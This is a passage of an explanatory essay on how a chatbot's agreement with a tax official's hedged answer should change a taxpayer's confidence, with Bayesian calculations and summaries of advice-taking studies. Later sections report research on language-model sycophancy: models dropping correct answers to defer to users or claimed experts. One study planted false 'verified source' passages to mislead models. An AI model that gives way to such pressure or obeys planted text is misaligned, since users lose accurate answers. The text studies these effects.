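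The formula is less useful for yes-or-no questions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it for right and wrong answers, and shows that it gives the exact spread of a group's average score if all members are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it doesn't determine how good a majority verdict will be. Suppose 101 advisers are each right 70% of the time. 60% of the time they all copy one answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The effective number of advisers is only about 1.7, but the majority is right about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for one adviser, because it is almost always right when nobody copies.

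The chance that all the sources are wrong together can also be far higher than it would be if they were independent. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen advisers were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the underlying variables that decided whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen were wrong on about 1.5% of questions. The copying model is therefore a better guide than the effective number for someone who has asked one question and received two yeses.

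### What the official meant

The official said "generally", so the answer could be a yes for the bakery owner's kitchen or only a remark about most kitchens. The chatbot's yes is evidence about the law, and only indirectly about what the official meant.

Suppose she considers the two readings equally likely. If the official meant yes for her kitchen, there is a 70% chance that it qualifies. If the official meant only that most kitchens qualify, suppose the answer is no evidence about one as unusual as hers, so the chance stays at 50%. After the phone call, the overall probability is 60%, halfway between the two. She then gets a yes from an independent AI that is right 80% of the time.

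For the law, the calculation is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%.

To judge what the official meant, she has to compare how likely the AI's yes was under each reading. If the official meant yes for her kitchen, the AI would say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the official meant only that most kitchens qualify, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The chance that the official meant yes for her kitchen is therefore 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.50), or about 55%.

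The same answer from the chatbot should raise her confidence in the deduction by 26 points and her confidence in what the official meant by only 5. Even the 5-point rise depends on the assumption that officials tend to mean yes when yes is correct. If the chatbot merely repeated her own account of the call, its answer shouldn't change her confidence in either.

If she remembers the call as a plain yes, she will put the probability that her kitchen qualifies at 90% instead of 86%. She will have used the chatbot's answer twice, first to decide what the official meant and then as separate confirmation of it. This is only a small error about the law, but she will also believe that the tax office approved her kitchen, when the chance that the official meant to do so is only slightly better than even.

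A chatbot could give her better evidence of what the official meant if she quoted the exact words and it had information on how the tax office uses them. She might learn that "generally" in IRS guidance often signals exceptions. That would be evidence against reading the call as approval, even if the chatbot's answer was that the kitchen qualified.

All these calculations also assume that the two sources answered the same question. The official may have said "generally" to exclude kitchens that a family also uses, while the chatbot assumed that she uses hers only for the bakery. Both answers could then be correct, and she could still lose the deduction.

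## Whether an AI's agreement makes people too sure of human guidance

By the last calculation, if an independent chatbot says yes, the bakery owner can justifiably raise her confidence in the deduction by 26 points, but her confidence that the official approved her kitchen by only 5. People rarely make such calculations. The closest experiments suggest that agreement makes them noticeably surer, even when it carries no information. The evidence is less clear on whether it also makes them trust the human more. Having an AI check a professional's work had no detectable effect on trust in one study, and in another the effect depended on how the check came about. None of these experiments asked people to interpret a hedged answer, so they can't show whether an AI's yes leads people to read "generally" as "yes".

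### Agreement as a cue to reliability

Pescetelli and Yeung's idea that people who never learn the right answer judge advisers by agreement rests on sound arithmetic. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions independently will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Given enough questions, she can tell which adviser is better without learning the answers. But she will underrate both if she counts every disagreement as the adviser's mistake, because some of the mistakes are hers.

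She can do better by taking her own confidence into account. If she is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right. If she is only 55% sure, she should hold the disagreement against the adviser much less. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and point out that it can work after a single question. It could therefore apply to the bakery owner, who asks each adviser only once. If the phone call left her 60% sure, the chatbot's yes is a modest reason to trust the chatbot. If she remembers the call as a plain yes and feels 90% sure, the same answer will impress her more. She may then treat the chatbot's answer as a reason to trust the official. This is partly justified when the two are independent, because agreement makes it more likely that both are reliable, but it can mislead her when they share mistakes.

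*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reports three experiments. Participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, judged which held more, rated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and answered again. About half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people's first answers were right about 70% of the time.

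In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers answered independently. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers influenced people's answers more, although people did not reliably rate them differently from the less accurate ones.

In the second experiment, also with 46 people, the advisers' answers were no longer independent of the participants' first answers. The researchers set how often each adviser would agree with a right first answer and with a wrong one. The last column of the table follows from those two rates.

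| Adviser | Agrees when the person is right | Agrees when the person is wrong | Chance that the person is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 75% |

One inaccurate adviser often agreed with people, and did so more readily when they were wrong than when they were right. That adviser's agreement should therefore have made people very slightly less sure of their answers. But people without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who often agreed, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some influence on how they revised their answers, though less than agreement did. Among people who got feedback, accuracy affected trust ratings more than agreement did, but they still trusted advisers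 who often agreed more than equally accurate ones who agreed less.

A chatbot that learned about home kitchens from the same booklet as the official could come close to this bad case. It would be about as likely to agree with the official's mistakes as with the correct answers.

The third experiment tested the role of confidence, using data from 48 people. All three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with the person equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. When the person's first answer was right, one adviser agreed 80% of the time if the person was confident and 60% if the person was unsure. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

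People without feedback put the most trust in the adviser who agreed when they were confident. They trusted that adviser more than the one who agreed at a constant rate, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference from the adviser who mostly agreed with their unsure answers was not. People who got feedback trusted the adviser who supported their unsure answers more than the one who supported their confident answers. This preference makes more sense, because support is most useful to someone who is in doubt.

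These experiments involved no AI, no official and no rules to interpret, and participants compared the advisers' answers with what they saw themselves over hundreds of rounds. Applying the results to the bakery owner assumes that she treats the official's answer as her own first answer. This is plausible because she had little other information, but the experiments did not test it.

### Choosing whom to ask again

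If agreement makes an adviser seem reliable, people may go back to advisers who agree with them. Jaquiery and Yeung tested this in nine experiments, reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, with 360 people in the analysis. Each person first worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which to hear from on each new question. Some people judged dots, as in the earlier work. Others dated historical events, such as the first four-minute mile, and some people in this group were given the right answer after each question in the first phase.

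The table gives the average share of choices that went to the first-named adviser. A share of 50% means no overall preference.

| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% (not significant) | 51% (not significant) | 17% |

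Without feedback, people in both tasks preferred the adviser who agreed more often. With feedback, that preference was no longer detectable, although the fall from 63% to 52% could have been due to chance.

Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people without feedback to choose the agreeing adviser over the accurate one. On average, these people showed no preference (bottom row), but individuals ranged from always choosing one adviser to always choosing the other. The researchers suggest that some people may value agreement and others accuracy, or that people form arbitrary preferences when they can't tell advisers apart. They also suggest that agreement may look suspicious to people who know they are guessing.

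The result is less comforting than it first seems. In the dots version, the agreeing adviser endorsed 80% of people's right answers and 80% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. It was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. The other adviser was right 80% of the time, yet people without feedback chose the agreeing one nearly half the time. People given feedback in the dates version chose the agreeing adviser on only 17% of questions.

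The bakery owner is like the people who got no feedback. When she has a question about a delivery van next year, she might go back to the chatbot or the tax office because their earlier answers agreed. That agreement wouldn't be a good reason to return to either one if both answers came from the same web page.

### When an AI confirms a person's own view

The experiments with dots and dates show how people come to trust an adviser over many questions. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tests how an AI's agreement affects confidence in a single answer, using an online study of self-diagnosis. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then received a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and chose and rated again. The researchers had written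 the recommendations in advance to confirm each participant's choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four.

Average confidence rose by 0.96 points, from 4.46 to 5.42, when the AI agreed, but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. Giving the AI a human-like voice rather than a machine-like one made no detectable difference, although participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy.

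Average confidence fell only slightly after disagreement because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. In 45.7% of these cases, people switched to another diagnosis and were 0.24 points more confident in it than they had been in the old one. In the other cases, people kept their diagnosis and their confidence fell by 0.36 points. After agreement, people changed their diagnosis only 1.2% of the time.

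Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.96 and 0.09 as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. But a perfectly rational person could show a similar gap. Suppose someone is 50% sure of the first diagnosis and gives each of the other two a 25% chance. She believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are evenly split between the wrong options. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 89%:

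(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If the AI recommends the second diagnosis instead, she should switch to it and be 73% sure:

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73

She ends up surer than she started in both cases, because after a disagreement she is rating a different answer.

The people who kept their diagnosis are better evidence of bias. If they had trusted the AI as much as the person in this example, their confidence in the original diagnosis should have dropped to 18%, a much larger fall than a third of a point on a seven-point scale. When Röthlingshöfer and colleagues repeated their comparison using only cases in which people kept their first choice, the gap between agreement and disagreement was still 1.08 points. This evidence is still not conclusive, because people may have kept their diagnosis in the cases where they thought the AI was unreliable,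 and the study did not measure their trust in it case by case.

The rise in confidence after agreement is easier to assess. The AI agreed with exactly half of each person's choices, whatever they were, so its agreement was no evidence about the illness. People still became almost a full point surer. They could not have known that the agreement was uninformative, so the rise shows less about their reasoning than about how easily a system that agrees for the wrong reasons could mislead them. They also gave their final answers faster after agreement, taking an estimated average of 2.6 seconds, compared with 4.7 after disagreement. Part of that difference is natural, since there is less to decide when an adviser agrees, but answering faster also leaves less time to notice a mistake.

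An AI's agreement can affect experts too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When an AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues call this "false confirmation".

The main difference is that these participants had formed their own views, whereas the bakery owner got hers from an official. If she has adopted the official's answer as her own, a similar rise in her confidence about the deduction seems likely. But the study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether she would also think better of the official or read more into the official's words. Its participants were also mostly under 35 and were diagnosing fictional patients. These differences may matter less than the missing adviser, but they limit how far the exact figures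 apply.

### Looking for support online

Searching the web after the chat doesn't necessarily correct a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants saw a long answer from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and could then research the question online.

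The participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received questions to look into, which the same model had written to help them test its claims. Overall, this half did no better than the other.

The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias. Someone who has just read that a contract is void might look for reasons why it is. But a wrong answer to a hard legal question may also have real support online, such as a page that states the general rule and leaves out an exception. Even a fair-minded reader could become more confident in the wrong answer after finding such a page. Official tax guidance can have much the same effect, as the MBA example showed.

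Asking the AI more questions may not help much either. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions of the same kind with an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. A second group also read short AI-written arguments for each of the two answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

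Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. People probably ask more about harder problems, so this doesn't mean that asking more questions causes mistakes. The difference fits Recchia and colleagues' suggestion that people had succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. On this account, the bakery owner would defer to the model because she doesn't know the answer.

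Participants in the main experiment started with an AI's answer and then looked for human sources, whereas she started with a human's answer and then asked an AI. Still, the experiment is the closest of these to legal research. It suggests that if she reads the IRS website after the chat, she may become surer of the deduction whether or not it is allowed.

### When an AI checks a professional's work

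The strongest evidence against the worry comes from experiments in which people watched an AI check a human expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play students who needed a course schedule. Each had one session with an academic adviser. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check the chosen courses, and some had an AI monitor the session automatically. In about half the sessions, the adviser missed an invalid course. The AI then caught the mistake, or an adviser without AI found it in a rule book. All the students ended up with a valid schedule, and the AI was never wrong.

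The AI's involvement had no significant effect on any rating of the adviser. The adviser's mistakes lowered every rating, even though each mistake was corrected. Among advisers who worked alone, average trust was 85 out of 100 for those who made no mistakes and 64 for those who did. The AI's corrections did not increase people's trust in it. People seem to have judged the adviser by the adviser's own performance, which would be a sensible way for the bakery owner to judge the official.

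But this study could easily have missed an effect of agreement. The relevant comparison is between advisers who made no mistakes, and it involves only 22 people whose adviser worked alone and 29 whose adviser asked the AI. Ratings varied so much that the two groups would have needed to differ by about 13 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Advisers working alone already scored 85, so the AI would have had to raise that to about 98. Kim and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis that favours no effect by factors of roughly 4 to 7, but it compares only the two kinds of AI involvement with each other, so it isn't evidence about whether having an AI makes a difference.

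The advice was also clear, since the university's rule book can settle whether a schedule follows the rules. Students therefore had little uncertainty for an AI to remove, unlike someone who has been told "that should generally be fine".

In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) moved the design to medicine, where the stakes are higher. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. At two points there was a possible problem with the scan. Depending on the version, the technician looked it up in a reference book, asked an AI, or was alerted by an AI that was monitoring the scan automatically. In half of the versions, the technician had made a mistake each time and corrected it. In the others, the book or the AI confirmed that the scan was fine.

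Of everything in these studies, the versions without mistakes most closely match the bakery owner's situation, because in them an AI confirms something a human expert has already done. The table compares how people in the two studies rated, from 1 to 7, the expertise of a professional who made no mistakes.

| Professional | Worked without AI | AI checked automatically | Professional asked the AI to check |
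|---|---|---|---|
| Academic adviser | 6.38 | 6.01 | 6.13 |
| Ultrasound technician | 4.78 | 6.17 | 5.41 |

Technicians received much higher ratings when the AI check was automatic. Across the versions with and without mistakes, their rated expertise was 5.71 with automatic checks and 4.61 without AI, a statistically significant difference. When the technician asked for the check, the rating was 4.99, not significantly higher than without AI. Trust followed the same pattern. For technicians who made no mistakes, it averaged 86 out of 100 with automatic checks, 69 without AI, and 70 when the technician asked for the check.

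An AI's confirmation can therefore raise trust in a human expert, at least in some settings. The AI confirmed the scan under both ways of checking, but the results differed, which suggests that the confirmation is only part of the explanation. A technician who stops to consult a book or an AI may look unsure. Some participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience, while others thought it conscientious. Several described the automatic check as a safeguard. The comments were few, and Kim and colleagues treat them as anecdotes. If they are representative, though, automatic checks helped partly because the technician never had to show doubt.

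It is also unclear why the two studies differ. Kim and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the higher stakes. The advising study used an interactive chat, while the medical study used a video, and the advisers' ratings had much less room to improve. The medical groups were also small, with 27 to 29 people each.

The study also cannot show that people trusted the technician too much. The AI was always right, so its approval was good evidence that the scan was sound, and some extra trust was justified. An experiment on excessive trust would need an AI that sometimes approves bad work.

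The bakery owner's check doesn't exactly match either version. She asked the chatbot herself, and the official never knew, so the check didn't make the official look unsure. But the word "generally" may already have had that effect, as reaching for the reference book may have for the technician. The studies don't show whether a chatbot's yes would remove that impression.

### The missing experiment

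None of these studies varies both how ambiguous the human's guidance is and whether an AI agrees with it. In Swider's study, the accountant and the chatbot both called the business meals a gray area, but no participant heard from both. Cauble's respondents read ambiguous official guidance without an AI's opinion. Kim and colleagues combined a human and an AI, but the human's work was clearly right or clearly wrong.

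An experiment to fill this gap could start with real questions to a tax office. Researchers would collect officials' first answers, some plain and some hedged, then show the same officials the full facts of each case and ask whether they would approve the deduction. Tax lawyers would separately decide what the law allows. The researchers would then know the legally correct answers and how often officials who first said "generally" went on to approve the deduction.

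Participants would each read one taxpayer's question and the official's answer, either plain or hedged. Some would then see an AI agree, some would see it disagree, and some would get no second answer. The group with no second answer would wait equally long before answering again, since people may become surer simply by thinking longer. In the simplest version, the AI would not know what the official had said. A further group could see a second human agree with the official, which would show whether an AI's agreement affects people differently from a human's.

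Participants would give three probabilities before and after the second answer: that the deduction is allowed (confidence in the answer), that this office's answers are generally correct (trust in the official), and that the official would approve this deduction after seeing the full facts (interpretation of the official's words). Existing experiments leave out the third.

The researchers should compare participants' probabilities with what the officials and lawyers eventually decided. A larger rise in confidence in the deduction after a hedged answer than after a plain one would not be enough to show that people are too sure. In the earlier calculation, even a perfect reasoner's confidence rises by 26 points after a hedged yes, from 60% to 86%, but by only 20 after a plain one, from 70% to 90%. Suppose that, across the hedged cases in which the AI agreed, participants put the chance of the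 official's approval at 80% on average, but the officials approved only 55%. The participants would be 25 points too sure of what the officials meant. If the group with no second answer was only 5 points too sure, the other 20 points would be due to the AI's agreement.

The groups would need to be larger than those in the studies of AI-checked experts. If participants' answers typically varied by about 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups 80% of the time would take about 100 people in each. The researchers could also ask participants a day later to write down what the official had said, and count how many still included the word "generally". They could also let participants spend part of their payment on a written answer from the official. If people who had seen the AI agree bought fewer written answers in the hedged cases, including those in which the official would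 have refused, the AI's agreement would have stopped some of them from asking a question they needed to ask.

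## How an AI's answer comes to depend on the human's

In the simplest version of that experiment, the AI would not know what the official had said. Outside a laboratory, the two answers can become linked in four ways. The bakery owner may tell the chatbot what the official said. She may give both the same incomplete description of her kitchen. The chatbot may have learned the rules from the IRS's web pages, or may look them up there while answering. Or the official may have used an AI to prepare their answer.

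Researchers have run many experiments on what AI models do when a user reports someone else's opinion. They have much less evidence on the other three, and some of it shows only that the link is possible.

### Telling the chatbot what the official said

The bakery owner might tell an AI that the tax office said she could deduct the kitchen, and ask whether that is right. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four AI models, Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, on messages of this kind. Each model answered 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about a short passage, 300 that took several steps of reasoning, and 300 about whether an action was moral. A typical message added, "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other versions, the group had one, three or five members, or consisted of friends or other AI models. The group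 was always unanimous, and its answer was right about half the time.

The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine advisers were wrong. A model that ignored the advisers would still match them whenever it made a mistake, so the last column gives the models' error rates without advice.

| Questions | Nine wrong experts | Nine wrong AI models | No advice (range across models) |
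|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Morality | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Friends had about as much influence as other AI models, so most of the humans' extra influence came from the word "experts". But nine experts are much more persuasive than one official on the phone. In a second experiment, each model heard from one human and one AI who disagreed. When the human was an expert, the models changed their original answers on only 7% of the factual questions and 13% of the moral ones. When they did change, they sided with the expert 81% to 95% of the time, but they usually sided with the AI if the human was a friend.

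A model may change its answer because it was unsure to begin with. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study) and counted a model as certain of its answer if it chose the same one every time. In a separate conversation, the model picked one of four options, and the researchers then asked it to consider a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to the fifth option.

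| Questions | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, unsure | Average of seven models, certain | Average of seven models, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |

Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer despite being certain. The label seems too strong for these figures, because the researchers only asked the model to consider the new option, without telling it that anyone believed it. In further tests, they told the model that the user believed the new option was correct, or that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models generally switched more for the user's belief than for the neutral wording, and more still for the experts' suggestion.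 For GPT-5.4 on economics questions, the experts' suggestion made a difference only when the model was unsure. A model might well be unsure about a deduction that depends on the facts of one kitchen.

Models can also distinguish between ranks of expert. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on questions from US medical licensing exams, each with a wrong hint attributed to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, while the first-year student's had almost no effect. Gemma abandoned 68 correct answers after the first-year student's hint, 117 after the third-year student's and 291 after the resident's.

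A chatbot's explanation isn't proof that it checked the answer, as two cases in this study show. In one, Gemma correctly worked out what a diabetic patient's urine test should show, then chose the physician's option even though it contradicted that reasoning. In the other, Qwen attributed a baby's caramel-like odour to the wrong disease, which made the physician's wrong answer look correct. Joswin and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't indicate how common such reasoning is.

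The bakery owner might also mention that her accountant agrees with the tax office. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, tested five small models on general-knowledge questions, with invented experts endorsing wrong answers. One version of Llama chose the endorsed answer 76% of the time with one expert and 96% of the time with two. It would have made some of these mistakes without an expert's endorsement. Placing the expert's claim at the end of the message instead of earlier raised the rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model.

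Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. In four of the five models, the expert's claim had more influence relative to the expert's credentials when the model gave in than when it resisted. They conclude that the claim matters more than the credentials. But every claim included the phrase "as explained by renowned authority in the latest research", so the claim itself also appealed to authority.

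### A study that found no effect of expertise

An earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested seven small models on general-knowledge questions. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is B" and B was wrong, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Agreement was about 13.6 points higher when the opinion was the user's own ("I believe") than when it was someone else's ("they believe"). On this evidence, the bakery owner's own hopes would sway a chatbot more than the tax office's opinion.

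Differences between the models can't fully explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues and Joswin and colleagues both tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. At least part of the conflict must come from differences in the messages or in the questions, which were all medical in the later study.

Joswin and colleagues point to several differences in the messages. Wang and colleagues mostly described levels of skill, such as being able to "work independently on common tasks", whereas a board-certified physician holds a recognised position. Wang and colleagues also paired experts with subjects at random, so someone who knew about machine learning might give an opinion on school biology. Their experts usually described their own expertise, which a model might reasonably discount because anyone can type "I am a professor".

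Later experiments support the last explanation. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models the same wrong answers to trivia questions in two forms. In one, the user claimed to be "a domain expert" and "pretty sure" of the answer, and in the other, a note attributed the answer to "the verified source". The table shows how much each form changed the share of wrong answers in five of the models.

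| Model | User claims to be an expert | Note cites a verified source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −3.1 points | +34.5 points |
| Grok-4.20 | +0.8 points | +79.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +20.8 points | +79.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | +15.2 points | +78.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −1.4 points | −0.1 points |

The position of the claim doesn't explain this gap. The note came before the question and the user's claim came after it, so if later claims have more influence, as Nguyen and colleagues found, the user's claim should have had more effect. Kumar and Chopra suggest that developers have trained models not to defer to users, and that this training doesn't carry over to sources. The pattern has exceptions. Gemini-3.1-Pro ignored both forms, and two models not shown in the table responded to the user between about three-quarters as much and nearly as much as they did to the source.

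The finding about "I believe" may hold as well. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. An unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but a source that seemed credible influenced them far more than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

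The most likely interpretation is that vague or irrelevant credentials add little to an opinion's influence on the AI's answer, while a relevant authority outside the conversation adds a lot. Nobody has yet varied the type of credential, its relevance and the speaker one at a time, so this remains a guess. If it is right, "the tax office told me" is one of the things the bakery owner could type that would influence the answer more.

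How she reports the hedge matters too. Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note. Gemma-4 was wrong on about 10% of questions without a note, about 13% when the note introduced a wrong answer with "one source suggests" and "might be", and 67% when the verified source stated the wrong answer. The weaker note was also vaguer about the source, so the hedge may not explain the whole difference. Still, if the bakery owner forgets the word "generally" and writes that the tax office said yes, the chatbot may follow a remark it would otherwise have disregarded.

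### When deference is reasonable

Tax officials know about tax, so an unsure model should give their views some weight. A model that changes its answer after hearing from an official isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

Suppose the chatbot's own analysis puts the chance that the kitchen qualifies at 40%, and it then learns that an official, who is right 70% of the time, said yes. Bayes' rule gives:

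odds that the kitchen qualifies = (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 1.56

That is a probability of about 61%, so the chatbot should change its answer from no to yes. If its own analysis had put the chance at only 10%, the official's yes would raise it to about 21%. The chatbot should then still say no, and saying yes would be excessive deference.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning to measure sycophancy. They ask a model for a probability three times, once with no opinion in the message, once with an unnamed person's opinion, and once with the same opinion from the user. Any shift for the unnamed person may be a fair response to evidence, so they count only the extra shift for the user as sycophancy. They found such shifts in predictions of how conversations would end and in moral and cultural judgments. The method doesn't require a known correct answer,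 so it can be used for questions like the bakery owner's. But it assumes that the user's opinion is no better evidence than the unnamed person's, which is wrong if only the user has seen the kitchen.

A desire for approval may also explain less of models' sycophancy than people usually assume. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat the user's claim as information and give it too much weight.

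This distinction affects the quality of the chatbot's answer, but even a reasonable chatbot can mislead the bakery owner. In the example above, the chatbot's own analysis counted slightly against the deduction, and it said yes only because the official had. She should be 61% sure, less than the 70% that a plain yes from the official would justify alone. But if she treats the chatbot's yes as independent, as in the earlier calculation, she will be 90% sure, because she counts the official's answer twice. The chatbot could prevent this by telling her what it would have concluded without the official's answer.

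Models differ widely in how often they defer. Shapira and colleagues gave them questions on which a user or an apparently trustworthy source contradicted the model's original answer. The source was right on half of these questions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. If the two models deferred to the official at these rates, the rates would be d, the chance in the earlier copying model that the AI repeats the official. With the accuracies assumed there, a yes from Opus 5 would justify being about 83% sure, and a yes from Sonnet 5 only about 70%, no more than the phone call did.

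Opus 5 also rejected many correct answers from trustworthy sources, so it isn't necessarily the better adviser overall. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they instructed models not to be sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

### Giving both the same incomplete facts

Even if the bakery owner doesn't tell the AI what the official said, the two answers can still be linked, because both rely on her description of the kitchen. If she doesn't mention to either of them that her family has breakfast there, both may wrongly assume that only the bakery uses it.

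Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that her description leaves out something that would reverse the answer. Even if the official and the chatbot never made a mistake about the facts they were given, she should be only 75% sure when both say yes. Asking a third adviser wouldn't help, and neither would using a chatbot that deferred to nobody, because each would be relying on the same description.

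An adviser who asks about the missing fact can keep the same omission from affecting both answers. If the official had asked whether anyone else uses the kitchen, the bakery owner would probably have mentioned it to the chatbot too. But if the official asked only about the oven and the floor area, she might conclude that only those facts matter and describe nothing else to the chatbot. This is speculation about how people behave after a call. It is still unknown how often people repeat the same omission to an official and an AI, or how often the AI asks the question that would expose it.

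### Answers drawn from the agency's own pages

A chatbot can also reproduce the agency's view even if the user doesn't mention the call, because it may have been trained on the agency's website. The best evidence for this is a 2024 study by Majithia and colleagues, cited in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). Its experiments suggest that gov.uk, the British government's main website, is an important part of the text AI models are trained on. The models also frequently cited the site when answering the kinds of questions citizens ask.

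AI search tools also cite US government sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists the websites that these tools cited most often, and the Environmental Protection Agency, the White House, Climate.gov, NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention together received about 4% of all citations. Two government-run collections of medical research received almost as many, but those mostly hold scientists' work rather than official guidance. The list is weighted heavily towards climate and health, so it is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would cite the IRS on a tax question.

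That share is probably higher, because a search for a tax rule is likely to return the tax agency's site. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chatbots that search the web mostly cite pages their searches returned, and that they favour pages from higher-ranked websites. The paper ranks websites by popularity, not legal authority, but a national tax agency's site would rank high on both.

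Developers have good reason to encourage AI tools to rely on government sources. *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI search tools on civic questions, measures how many of the pages they cite come from government sites, on the grounds that only those sites can settle questions about benefits, eligibility and procedures. For a question about federal tax, a perfect score would require citing only federal sites. Relying on these sites makes a chatbot's answer more likely to be correct, which is sensible for someone who asks only the chatbot, but it also makes the answer less useful as a second opinion for someone who has already phoned the IRS.

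Retrieved text can also override the answer a model would otherwise give. Kumar and Chopra put a false claim attributed to a "verified source" into a passage laid out like a document the model had looked up. Four models then answered 41% to 70% of questions wrong, although they would have got some of these wrong anyway. The researchers wrote the passages themselves instead of running a real search. A real IRS page would seldom be plainly false, but it might omit an exception, as simplified guidance often does, and the chatbot could then omit it too.

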